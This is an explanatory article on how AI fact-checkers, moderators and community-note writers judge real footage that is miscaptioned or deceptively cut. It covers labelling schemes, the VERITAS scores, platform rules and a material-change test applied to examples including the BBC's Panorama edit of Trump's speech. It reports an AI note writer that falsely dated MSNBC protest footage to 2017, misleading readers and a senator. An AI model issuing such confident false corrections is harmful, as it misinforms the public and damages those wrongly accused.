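# How AI systems should judge authentic footage that is edited or stripped of context to mislead

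## What misleading but authentic footage is, and why AI systems now judge it

Authentic footage is image, video or audio recorded from real events, with no content generated or painted in. It can still mislead. A false caption can place a real scene in the wrong city or year, and a cut can make a speaker appear to hold a view that the full recording contradicts. Professional fact-checkers have dealt with such material for years, but since 2025 AI systems have taken on a growing part of the work: chatbots that answer questions about a post, automated moderators, and programs that draft the short corrections shown under social media posts.

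Three invented examples show different ways a video can mislead even when a camera recorded every frame. Someone films a warehouse burning in Porto, and someone else posts the video, uncut, with the caption "Marseille tonight". A mayor tells a council meeting, "We will close the Northside clinic. We will do it only after the new one across the road has opened," and a clip of the speech stops after the first sentence. A minister says early in a speech that "people who cheat the pension system cost all of us money" and, fifteen minutes later, that "nurses who worked through the winter deserve our thanks". An editor joins the start of the first sentence to the end of the second, so the minister appears to say that people who cheat the pension system deserve our thanks.

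The fire video is miscaptioned footage, which is authentic footage that someone presents with a false time, place, person or event. Researchers usually call it "out-of-context" media. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) applies that term to an image whose caption misrepresents one or more details, such as the date, the location or the event. The clinic and pension clips contain deceptive edits, which are cuts, splices, crops or speed changes that make authentic footage convey something materially different from the full recording. The difference must be material because almost every speech on the evening news is trimmed. Fact-checkers might also label the clinic clip "missing context", a term they use for material that is accurate but misleads by what it leaves out. A looser term, "cheapfake", covers all three clips. It means media that someone made misleading with simple tools or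 a false caption, and the term is politically disputed.

### Why a detector of AI-generated images cannot settle these cases

Much of the public worry about false media concerns fabrication, as do many of the tools for detecting it. In November 2026, Hutchinson reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the social network X was testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may contain AI-generated material. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) explain in *AMMeBa*, a large survey of fact-checked media, that older forensic methods examine an image's pixels for irregularities in compression and noise. These methods have nothing to find when a false claim accompanies an unaltered picture.

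A perfect detector would correctly label the fire video "not AI-generated", but that result doesn't show whether the city is Porto or Marseille. Some readers will even take it as support for the caption. The mayor's next sentence would expose the trick in the clinic speech, but it is not in the file. Forensic tools are a little more useful for the pension speech, since a splice can leave a jump in the picture or a break in the background sound. But honest editors splice speeches too, and finding the join does not show whether it changed what the minister meant. A provenance record (signed data attached to a file that states how it was captured and edited) has the same limit, since it might show that an editor made a cut but not whether the cut mattered.

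The evidence needed to judge the clip is outside it. Dufour and colleagues argue that to identify a false context, a checker has to find inconsistencies among several claims about the same image and work out the order in which people made them. The evidence could be an earlier upload with a Porto caption in the case of the fire, and it is the full recording in the case of the two speeches.

The AI systems that attempt this are mostly vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Such a model can compare a caption with a scene and, if it has a search tool, look for earlier copies. Models vary widely in how much of a video they receive. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on real fact-checked claims. Two of Google's Gemini models processed the videos directly, while every other model got five evenly spaced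 frames and a transcript of the speech. Five frames are probably enough for a burning warehouse, but in the pension speech they would almost certainly miss the join, and the transcript would read as one fluent sentence.

A system's verdict is its conclusion about a clip and the claim made with it. A false alarm is a verdict that honest footage is misleading, and a miss is a verdict that misleading footage is honest. The system can also abstain by stating that the evidence does not settle the question.

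AI systems can also wrongly flag accurately presented footage as misleading. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a case from October 2025, when the news channel MSNBC posted video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI program drafted a correction that wrongly dated the video to 2017, which would have made it old footage presented as new, like the fire video. The draft was never approved for public display, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that has since disappeared, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. A later output from the program acknowledged the error.

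The questions about the fire and the Boston crowd have factual answers, but whether the clinic clip misleads *materially* is a judgement on which competent people can disagree. Researchers measure how much they disagree using inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same rating, often corrected for chance agreement.

### Three jobs an AI system may have

What a false alarm or a miss costs depends on what the system is there to do.

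On X, users can tag Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, or Perplexity, a rival, under a post and ask whether it is true. The chatbot works from the question, the post and whatever its search tools find, and it posts its verdict as a reply. The correction reaches the person who asked and anyone else who reads the thread, but the fire video keeps circulating with its caption.

A moderator applies the wording of a platform's rule to a post, usually without anyone having asked a question. The rule may be much narrower than "is this misleading?". Under the policy in Meta's *Community Notes* (updated September 2026), Meta removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm, and content likely to contribute directly to interference with political processes. Human teams and machine-learning systems both enforce its rules. The fire video might qualify for removal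 if it sent people running from a building in Marseille. The clinic speech probably would not, however unfair it is to the mayor. A moderator's verdict can take a post down, so its false alarms silence people who posted something true.

Platforms also have milder penalties. Under the fact-checking programme that Meta used to run in the United States, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*), and automated systems could immediately copy the label to duplicates.

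A note writer drafts a community note, a short correction or addition that appears under a post once users who usually disagree have rated it helpful. The scoring method, called bridging, measures a note's support across opposed groups of raters rather than its total votes. The writer sees the post and has to find its own evidence. On Meta's platforms, a note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. That is enough room to correct a location ("this is Porto") but tight for explaining how an editor built a sentence out of two others. The draft only triggers a vote. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's system, in which AI programs propose notes, human raters decide which ones the public sees, and the raters' limited attention is the main constraint on the design.

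Even a published note restricts a post less than a moderator's penalty does. Meta states that a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it. Readers may still respond to the note. CJR cites research on X in which posts with a visible note drew fewer reposts and likes.

### How common such footage is

AMMeBa is the most complete historical count. Its 83 raters reviewed 135,838 fact checks, most published after 2016, and recorded what kind of media each false claim relied on. Towards the end of the period, about 80% of the claims involved media. More than 60% of those included video, which had been more common than still images since 2022. The raters also recorded how images were used to deceive. False context was the most common method, ahead of altering the picture, at every point with enough data. In most of those cases, the false context came from text on the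 image. For example, "Marseille tonight" might be printed across a picture of flames and so appear on every copy. Using the same survey, Tonglet and colleagues report that out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023.

AI-generated images were rare in AMMeBa's data until spring 2023, and the data stop in November of that year. Rothermel and colleagues, who collected fact checks up to March 2026, found that AI-generated media accounted for more than 25% of fact-checked claims by the last quarter of 2025, while the share of unaltered media fell.

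False context is still common, though. In the set of claims the researchers released, 5,726 of 12,019 images and videos appeared in a false context, and 3,659 were fabricated, a category that includes altered and forged media as well as AI output. The categories overlap, since an AI-generated image of a fire with a false caption counts in both, so the 5,726 are not all authentic footage. Half the claims in the set are true, and the researchers made most of these by correcting false claims and keeping the pictures. The share with a false context would therefore be higher among the claims fact-checkers actually encounter.

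Neither project counted trimmed or spliced speeches separately. AMMeBa's detailed categories cover only still images. In the VERITAS data, only 192 claims failed for leaving out crucial context, but the procedure stops once it finds a false context or a false statement, so a clip like the clinic speech could easily be counted under another heading. The figures also depend on what fact-checkers choose to check, as well as on how much misleading footage there is. Dufour and colleagues, for example, saw a burst of repeated fact checks about the same AI images in early 2023, which soon died down. The figures are therefore best read as rough proportions.

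### How the work passed to machines

On X, much of the shift to AI fact-checking came from users themselves. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity there between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots.

In September 2025 X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes. That November CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes, according to a count by the publication Indicator that Mündges cites. A higher display rate helps explain the rise. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, found that AI accounts had written only 7.4% of all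 notes, but that 18.0% of their notes were displayed publicly, more than double the rate for notes by humans. Some outsiders build AI note writers, but DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six that now dominate the system.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved away from professional fact-checkers without handing their work directly to AI. According to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, the company announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme, now closed, and introduce community notes. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where professional fact-checking continues for now and no notes are public yet. Meta hopes notes will eventually replace the programme there but has given no timetable, according to the AFP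 report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta says nothing has changed in other countries. The Oversight Board objects to the plan, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

Notes have not fully replaced professional fact-checking in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. Meta replied that its system is new and already labels twice as many posts a day as the old US programme did. Mantzarlis's figures and Meta's claim could both be right if volunteers are annotating different posts from the ones professionals would pick.

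The number of fact-checking projects has fallen modestly. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the annual count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, lists 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. CJR's 2025 claim that "the age of professional fact-checking on social media is over" was therefore too strong. Most of the decline came in 2025, when 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped. In the first five months of 2026 the count fell by only four more. Many of the remaining projects also depend on Meta, which is weighing whether to do without them. In a survey published in March 2025 by the International Fact-Checking Network, almost two-thirds of respondents took part in Meta's programme, and those organisations had drawn about 45% of their revenue from Meta, on average, the year before.

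## The categories used to label edited and miscaptioned footage

Fact-checkers, researchers and platforms define the categories of misleading footage differently. The clip of the clinic speech, for example, stops before the mayor's second sentence. A fact-checker who follows the Washington Post's guide would call that "missing context", while a moderator who follows X's written rules would call it "manipulated" media. Two AI systems that use different categories could therefore agree on every fact about the clip and still label it differently.

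### The Washington Post guide and the tags that grew from it

The Washington Post's fact-checking team published a guide to manipulated video in 2019, hoping that newsrooms and platforms would adopt a common vocabulary. The guide has three branches with two types in each. VideoNuze, a trade site, listed the definitions at the launch:

- Missing context: "misrepresentation" is unaltered video presented inaccurately, and "isolation" is a brief clip from a longer video that creates a false narrative.
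- Deceptive editing: "omission" means cutting large portions and presenting the rest as complete, and "splicing" means joining separate videos so that the story changes.
- Malicious transformation: "doctoring" means altering the frames, for instance by cropping, changing the speed or dubbing the sound, and "fabrication" means making false images or audio with AI.

Under these definitions, the Porto fire captioned "Marseille tonight" is misrepresentation. The clinic speech is isolation, so the guide groups it with the fire even though someone cut it. The pension speech is harder to place. The closest match is omission, since the editor removed fifteen minutes and presented the rest as continuous. The editor also joined two sentences, but the guide's definition of splicing concerns separate videos. Slowing a speech until the minister sounded drunk would be doctoring, which is in the same branch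 as AI-generated deepfakes even though a camera recorded every frame.

Glenn Kessler, who edited the Post's fact-checking column, told First Draft in *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video* that the team spent five or six months building categories from the kinds of videos it had already checked. The team wanted labels that people would understand instantly, but it didn't test them on an audience. When the interviewer asked whether people know what "doctored" means, Kessler said he hoped so.

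The guide became the model for MediaReview, a set of tags that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines and platforms can read the findings automatically. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020) describes it as a sibling to ClaimReview, the older tagging system for fact checks in general. The draft covered in Nieman Lab's *Is this video "missing context," "transformed," or "edited"?* (2020) had six ratings: authentic, missing context, cropped, transformed, edited and image macro.

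The draft went further than the guide by rating the footage and the claims in it separately. It counted a Trump campaign advertisement as an authentic video with one false claim and one exaggeration. A video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, appear to slur her words counted as "transformed", and the implied claim that she was drunk was false. Yet the drafters justified "transformed" by saying the video was "selectively edited", which sounds like a different category. Working fact-checkers were also inconsistent. Three tagged fact checks of a misleading Joe Biden clip used five descriptions between them, including "out of context", "deceptively edited" and "false".

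Schema.org, which maintains shared vocabularies for web data, now lists six codes in *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*: original, missing context, edited or cropped, transformed, staged, and satire or parody. A fact-checker can usually apply more than one. The codes describe a piece of media as published in a particular context, so the same file can be "original" in one post and "missing context" in another.

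The clinic speech still fits two of the current definitions. *DecontextualizedContent* defines missing context to include "sharing brief clips from a longer video to mislead viewers", and *EditedOrCroppedContent* covers "editing out large portions from a video". A clip of one sentence from a long speech does both. The second definition is also too broad for video. It covers a still image only if the crop misleads, but its description of video begins with any footage that someone has "edited or rearranged", which, read literally, includes most television news reports. *TransformedContent* still groups speed changes with deepfakes, as the Post did.

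*MediaReview* (2022), from the Duke Reporters' Lab, reports that 43 fact-checking outlets had used the tags on 1,156 images and videos by February 2022. The outlets rated 56% of these "missing context" and 20% "original", and many of the originals were genuine videos of people making false claims. The 56% is hard to interpret because it combines wrong captions with isolated clips. Adoption has also stayed low, with the tags appearing on fewer than 1,000 web domains in Google's index in May 2026. Google had already stopped showing ClaimReview results in its search pages, as Poynter (2025) reported, which left publishers with less reason to tag anything.

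### What the research definitions cover

The research term "out-of-context" requires a false detail in the caption, so it fits the fire footage but not a clinic clip captioned "Mayor speaks at Tuesday's council meeting", because every word of that caption is true.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, instead classify footage by how it was edited, and their scheme needs no caption. They divide edits to a single video into selective omission, causal inversion (reordering events so that a victim's retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack) and manipulative montage, which creates an unsupported impression without reversing cause and effect. Edits that combine several videos can tell a story that none of the sources shows, distort how serious a real event was, or present footage as being from the wrong time or place.

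Their montage category probably fits a 2020 video of Pelosi tearing up President Trump's State of the Union address. The video showed her tearing the pages at key moments in the speech, but she did it only once, at the end (Poynter, 2020). The Porto fire footage doesn't fit naturally into the scheme, because the false-context category requires an editor to create the context by splicing, and nobody edited that footage.

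| Clip | Washington Post guide | Current MediaReview code | Out-of-context definition | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto fire captioned "Marseille" | Misrepresentation | Missing context | Fits | No clear category |
| Clinic speech, stopped early | Isolation | Missing context, or edited | Only if the caption is wrong | Selective omission |
| Pension speech, two sentences joined | Omission | Edited | Only if the caption is wrong | Selective omission |
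| Speech slowed down | Doctoring | Transformed | Only if the caption is wrong | Perhaps montage |

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, criticise existing schemes for using ambiguous categories and leaving many cases unclassified. They cite the AMMeBa survey's taxonomy, which did not cover about 40% of the images that raters annotated with it. They built a broader taxonomy from X posts with community notes, in seven languages. Images that gave a slanted picture of the truth were among the most common types they found. These still images mislead in a similar way to the clinic speech, and a definition based on false dates and places would miss them.

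### How the VERITAS scores work

Rothermel and colleagues designed the VERITAS scheme to separate faults that a label such as "half true" runs together. It has four scores:

- Media authenticity measures whether the image or video is genuine. Fabricated media can be AI-generated, forged by hand, or "manipulated", meaning that someone altered a real recording to change its meaning.
- Media contextualisation measures whether the post presents the image or video as what it is.
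- Veracity measures whether the claim in words is true.
- Context coverage measures whether a true claim misleads because it omits something crucial.

Each score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means complete uncertainty. A score below −1/3 is a negative decision and one above +1/3 is a positive decision. Anything between them means "not enough information". A fifth score, integrity, gives the overall result:

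integrity = the lowest of contextualisation, veracity and context coverage

The judge works through the scores in order and stops after a negative decision on contextualisation or veracity, because later scores would make little difference to the result.

The fire video scores +1 for authenticity because it is a real recording, but −1 for contextualisation because it is attributed to the wrong place. The judge stops there, and integrity is −1. To build the dataset, the researchers had four language models score each claim based on the professional fact check, then averaged the scores. If the models gave the fire video −1, −1, −2/3 and −1/3 for contextualisation, the average would be −3/4. The researchers discarded claims on which the models' scores differed by more than 1, but this claim would be kept because the gap is only 2/3.

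A system that cannot find the Porto upload should score contextualisation near 0 and continue the assessment. If it also finds no report of a fire in Marseille that would settle the claim, veracity is near 0 too. Integrity is then about 0, which amounts to an abstention.

For the clinic speech, suppose the caption is "Mayor tells council the Northside clinic will close". The clip shows the right mayor at the right meeting, so contextualisation is +1. The mayor did say it, so veracity is also +1. But the post leaves out the new clinic across the road, so context coverage and integrity are both −1. The reason for the integrity score depends heavily on the caption. If it read "Northside patients to be left with no clinic", the claim would be false and the judge would stop at veracity. A stricter judge might stop earlier, because the clip misrepresents the speech. Integrity is −1 in all three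 cases, but the fault recorded is different in each.

| Score | Porto fire, "Marseille tonight" | Clinic speech, accurate caption | AI-made picture, captioned as AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media authenticity | +1 | Disputable | −1 |
| Media contextualisation | −1 (stop) | +1 | +1 |
| Veracity | Not scored | +1 | +1 |
| Context coverage | Not scored | −1 | +1 |
| Integrity | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The integrity score doesn't depend on whether the footage is authentic, so a genuine video can fail, as the fire video does, and a fabricated picture can pass if the post discloses that it is fabricated. This is sensible because the harm comes from what viewers are led to believe.

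The authenticity score is not clear-cut, because the "manipulated" tag depends on a change of meaning. A judge could reasonably apply that tag to the clinic or pension speech, and footage made entirely of camera frames would then count as "fabricated". This would not affect the integrity score, but it would change any count of how much misleading media is authentic.

### What platforms prohibit, and X's label

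A platform's rule has to settle whether a clip misleads and whether it is harmful enough to act on. X's *Authenticity* (2025) has separate tests for manipulated and out-of-context media. Media counts as manipulated if someone deceptively alters it in a way that fundamentally changes its meaning, then shares it as authentic. The alteration can affect the "composition, sequence, timing, or framing", remove sound or pictures, or change the subtitles. Media counts as out of context if it is unmanipulated but someone presents it with a false source, place, time or identity, or misquotes what a person in it says. In both cases the post must also be capable of causing widespread confusion on public issues, affecting public safety or causing serious harm.

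The fire falls under X's out-of-context test, while the clinic speech, the pension speech and a slowed-down speech all fit its manipulated test. X therefore separates wrong captions from edits of any kind, whereas the Post's guide groups the clinic speech with the fire. X allows people to share such media in non-deceptive ways, so a post can show the clip to debunk it. X also says it may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading.

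Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) covered media "likely to result in" widespread confusion, while X's 2025 text covers media that "can result in" it. The change matters for an automated moderator because a misleading clip about one town's clinic might well meet the newer wording but not the older one. X's threshold is also lower than Meta's threshold for removing misinformation, which requires that the content be likely to contribute directly to harm.

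TikTok's *Misinformation* (2025), part of the company's advertising policy, singles out manipulated content that viewers would mistake for the work of a reputable source, such as a news outlet or government agency. The policy applies whether or not the advertiser meant to mislead.

In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted a "manipulated media" label for posts with edited or fake visuals. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) noted that the announcement did not explain how the label worked, and that an altered photograph of a protester's arrest that the White House had shared did not carry the label.

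The label was already in use by then. PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels* (2025) describes it appearing in November 2025 on a faked video about the location of a US government account, with a link to the Authenticity policy. Users could therefore read a general rule, but X had not published criteria for the label, such as who or what applies it, how certain they must be, and whether a false caption is enough. The label would be wrong on the Porto fire video, because nobody manipulated the footage.

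X uses a narrower category in its payment programme. In March 2026 it announced penalties for people in the programme who post AI-generated war video without a label. The rule doesn't cover old war footage passed off as new, a problem that 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) describes as already familiar from earlier conflicts.

### Cases that sit on the borders

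Satire is difficult to label because the same video can be a joke in one post and deceptive in another. Suppose a comedy account sets the mayor's speech to music and edits it so that the mayor seems to be gleefully closing every clinic in town. X requires parody accounts to identify themselves in their name and profile, but that information is lost when someone downloads the video and reposts it. MediaReview has a code for satire, but VERITAS does not. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that satire mostly fails under their scheme, even though its humorous intent could justify a pass. An AI system therefore has to judge each post individually, including whether its viewers would recognise the joke.

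The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it misleads. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) compares two photographs. An unknown editor retouched John Filo's prize-winning picture of the 1970 Kent State shootings for aesthetic reasons, and magazines printed the retouched version, but the edit didn't change its meaning in any important way. In the other picture, a simple crop removed the Black players in the front row and allowed people to tell a different story about it. VERITAS likewise doesn't count a logo or watermark as manipulation, because neither creates a misleading impression.

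A compilation of ten storms from ten years is misleading if it is titled "Last night's storm", but not if it is titled "A decade of storms". The first title is harder to judge when nine of the ten clips do show last night's storm and the tenth shows an older, much worse one. Yu and colleagues would call that a distortion of the event's magnitude. VERITAS gives each video one contextualisation score, so a judge has to decide whether one misleading clip should lower the score for the whole video. It probably should if the old clip shows the worst damage, since viewers will remember that.

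VERITAS can score a true report too low when it uses old footage honestly as illustration. A true report about a hospital strike, for example, might carry an old picture of a hospital corridor. Rothermel and colleagues say the correct contextualisation label for a loosely related image like this is "not enough information", which scores around 0. Because integrity takes the lowest score, the report cannot score above about 0, even if veracity and context coverage are both +1. A system that followed the rule strictly would abstain on much ordinary journalism. The judge could leave contextualisation out when an image is plainly decorative, but would still have to check that viewers won't take it for a picture of the event.

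### Separate scores or one label

The case for separate scores is that different faults need different corrections. A correction to the fire footage has to name the right city, while a correction to the clinic speech has to restore the missing sentence. A single "manipulated" or "misleading" label does neither. A single label can also mislead. Photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on pictures they had barely edited or only cropped. PetaPixel reports that Meta now uses "AI info" instead, which is less accusatory but less informative.

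The case against separate questions is that people find them harder to answer consistently. Rothermel and colleagues compared their automated scores with those of human annotators, after reducing both to negative, uncertain or positive. The two matched on 97.5% of claims for integrity, but on only 91.3% of images and videos for contextualisation and 72.8% for authenticity. Agreeing that a post misleads is apparently easier than agreeing on what kind of fault it has. The annotators had read the professional fact check first, so these figures overstate how well people would agree from the clip alone.

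The 99.1% agreement on context coverage is weak evidence that judges would catch omissions in cases like the clinic speech. More than 98% of the claims in the released dataset that reached that step passed it, so a judge who never noticed an omission would score almost as well.

Simple labels are quick to read, but neither Kessler's hopes for "doctored" nor Meta's experience suggests that readers will understand them as intended. It is probably best to keep the separate scores inside the system and give readers a sentence that states the fault, such as "This fire was in Porto". Readers can understand that sentence without learning a set of labels, and they can check it.

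## How to tell whether an edit changes the meaning

Every clip leaves something out. The mayor's two sentences about the Northside clinic come from a longer speech, which follows years of argument about the city's health budget. Even if a clip includes both sentences, a supporter of the mayor could complain that it omits a report on the old building's leaking roof, and an opponent could complain that it omits a broken promise from the last election. If a checker may write "missing context" whenever more context exists, the label fits every clip, and the checker will probably choose which clips to label based on their own politics.

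A usable standard has to reject the one-sentence clinic clip without rejecting all the others, so it has to start from how a true recording can give someone a false belief. Accepting only full recordings would rule out television news, and even the full speech omits what the mayor said the day before. Condemning a clip only if something in it is false would let the clinic clip pass, because the mayor did say "We will close the Northside clinic."

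### How a true recording misleads

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them by giving as much information as they need, staying relevant and putting things in a sensible order. They use these assumptions to work out an unstated meaning, which Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Even if every word is true, the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher with anything better to say would have said it.

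Viewers bring similar assumptions to a clip. Someone who watches the mayor announce the clinic's closure assumes that the next sentence did not change the meaning, since a person sharing the clip in good faith would have included a sentence that did. Someone who hears two phrases run together in the pension clip assumes that the speaker said them together, in that order. The clips mislead viewers who make these assumptions.

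Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature. The referee could add, "I don't mean to suggest any weakness in philosophy." An editor can do the same with a visible break between excerpts or a caption such as "from two points in the speech". This changes the impression the same cut leaves, so a system needs to check how the joins are presented as well as where they are.

A clip differs from a conversation because two people are communicating at once, the mayor who chose the words and the editor who chose where to cut them off. Viewers attribute the editor's false suggestion to the mayor.

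Jennifer Saul, another philosopher, argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that choosing a misleading truth over a lie does not generally make the deception any better, though there may be exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms. In one of Saul's cases, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The visitor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died, and answers only that he was happy and healthy yesterday. If Saul is right, people who defend a misleading clip by pointing out that every frame is real have not excused it.

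A checker cannot use implicature alone as a standard, because viewers infer different things from the same clip. A reporter who covers the council might assume that a replacement clinic is planned and draw no false conclusion. A standard therefore has to specify whose conclusions count and which conclusions are important enough to consider.

### The "material change" test for quotations

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem with printed quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, a 1991 libel case. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued over an article by Janet Malcolm containing quotations that did not match the tapes of their interviews. The majority refused to treat every change beyond grammar as a falsehood, because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and even those with a tape have to make rambling answers readable. Under the Court's test,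 a deliberate alteration is a knowing falsehood only if it causes a "material change in the meaning conveyed" by the statement. The majority saw no workable way to separate tidying from distortion except by how a reasonable reader would understand the words.

The Court then applied the test to six passages. On tape, Masson said he "just liked" a family name he had adopted, but the article quoted him as saying "it sounded better". The Court found that difference immaterial. In another passage, Malcolm had changed the meaning largely by cutting, as in the clinic clip. Masson said that a senior colleague, Kurt Eissler, had urged him to keep quiet about losing his job because silence was honourable, would save face, and might even get him reinstated. Masson commented that Eissler "had the wrong man". The article kept the appeal to honour and dropped the other reasons, so Masson seemed to be calling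 himself the wrong man to do the honourable thing. The trial court had treated this cut as an editorial judgement that judges should leave alone, but the Supreme Court held that the difference was material.

The justices also rejected a more lenient rule that would have allowed an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the person had said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is reporting someone's words, not interpreting them. Viewers have even more reason to assume this about video, because they can see the person speaking. An editor who thinks the mayor is abandoning Northside can say so in the commentary, but should not cut the speech so that the mayor appears to say it.

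Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, dissented from this part of the ruling. White thought that a reporter who knowingly attributes unspoken words to someone has already published a falsehood, and that the majority's test allowed reporters to "lie a little, but not too much". He also considered the test harder to manage. The majority's approach suits footage better, though it requires more judgement. The video equivalent of White's approach would be a rule against every undisclosed join, which would be much easier to automate. It would catch the pension clip, but it would also catch an interview with a cough cut out, and it would miss the clinic clip, which stops early.

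The ruling concerns legal liability, a narrower question than whether a clip misleads. Even in the Masson case, a material change was not enough to establish liability. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two later trials found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

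### Editing rules in newsrooms

News organisations have developed similar standards outside the courts. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines in force in 2024 tell staff not to mislead audiences knowingly and materially, and warn against cutting between scenes in a way that gives a materially misleading impression of events. The code of ethics of the National Press Photographers Association, a US body for visual journalists, tells members to preserve the integrity of an image's content and context when editing. It also forbids changes to pictures or sound that can mislead viewers or misrepresent the people shown.

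An editor who misleads viewers by accident has broken the photographers' rule but may not have broken the BBC's, which includes the word "knowingly". The BBC's rule also allows immaterial errors, while the photographers' code sets no explicit threshold. Both rules were written for people who have the whole recording and know why they made each cut. An AI system usually has neither advantage, so it needs a test that an outsider can apply.

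### A test that compares two lists

Such a test can compare what people would take from the clip with what they would take from the original:

1. List what an ordinary viewer would conclude from the clip and its caption, including anything the viewer would infer.
2. List what the same viewer would conclude from the full recording.
3. Look for a claim on the clip's list that the full recording contradicts or leaves unsupported.
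4. Decide whether that claim matters, meaning that it would change a reasonable person's view of what the speaker said or what happened.

The edit is misleading if at least one claim that matters fails the comparison. For the one-sentence clinic clip, the viewer's list might be "the clinic will close" and "people in Northside will lose their local clinic". The full recording supports the first claim but contradicts the second, because the new clinic will already be open across the road. That difference matters to anyone who uses the old clinic.

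The clip that includes both of the mayor's sentences passes this test. The leaking roof and the broken promise might affect whether a viewer approves of the mayor, but neither overturns anything the clip led the viewer to believe. More context can always be added, but it counts against a clip only when it overturns a belief that the clip created.

Using the same viewer for both lists also prevents an AI system from blaming the edit for a belief that comes from the viewer's prejudice. Someone who already dislikes the mayor may watch the clip and conclude that the mayor is corrupt. The full recording doesn't support that conclusion, but the same person would probably reach it after watching all of it.

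The test still leaves room for argument. Any claim about an "ordinary viewer" is an assumption unless someone asks real people. A platform could show the clip to one group and the full passage to another, then ask both what the mayor had announced. That would be too slow for most posts but worthwhile for a prominent dispute. Political views can also still influence the decision about what "matters", although with a written list the checker must at least name the false belief, which a critic can then dispute.

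A full recording has no natural boundary either. If the mayor first mentioned the replacement clinic at a press conference the next morning, the clip would be a fair account of the speech, but a post using it to describe the city's policy could still leave out something crucial. A reasonable default is to compare the clip with the continuous event it came from, plus anything else the caption makes claims about.

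### The Panorama edit of Trump's speech

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast an hour-long documentary called *Trump: A Second Chance?*. It included 12 seconds of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given before supporters attacked the Capitol. Trump later sued, and his *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Trump, 2025) gives the words as aired and the passages as spoken, with their timings.

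| Words as aired, in order | Place in the speech | Setting in the full speech |
|---|---|---|
| "We're going to walk down to the Capitol" | In a passage timed at 14:52 | Trump went on to say that they would "cheer on our brave senators" |
| "and I'll be there with you." | In the same passage, slightly earlier | Trump was telling the crowd they would walk down after the speech |
| "And we fight. We fight like hell" | In a passage timed at 69:30 | Trump had just said that "something's really wrong" |
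| "if you don't fight like hell, you're not going to have a country anymore." | Directly after the line above | The speech ended at 70:53 |

Some press reports put the gap at 50 minutes and others at 55. The timings in the complaint put it at 54 minutes and 38 seconds, and the BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) says it was around 54 minutes.

Judging by the transcript in the complaint, Trump promised to be there and then named the Capitol, so the edit also swapped the two opening phrases. That change is harmless because a viewer of either version would conclude that the crowd was going to walk to the Capitol and that Trump planned to go too. The dispute is over the join before "And we fight".

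The film also omitted a line from 15:48, less than a minute after the first passage, in which Trump said the crowd would soon be marching to the Capitol "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard". *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (Turley, 2026), a law professor's commentary, wrongly puts this line less than a minute after "fight like hell", where it would directly qualify those words. An AI system that relied on the commentary to judge the BBC's edit would get the order of the speech wrong.

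The two lists for the Panorama clip come out as follows.

| What an ordinary viewer would probably conclude from the clip | What the full recording supports |
|---|---|
| Trump told the crowd they would walk to the Capitol | Supported |
| Trump said he would go with them | Supported |
| Trump said they would lose their country unless they fought like hell | Supported |
| Trump told them, in one continuous statement, to go to the Capitol and fight there | Not supported, and in tension with the "peacefully" line |

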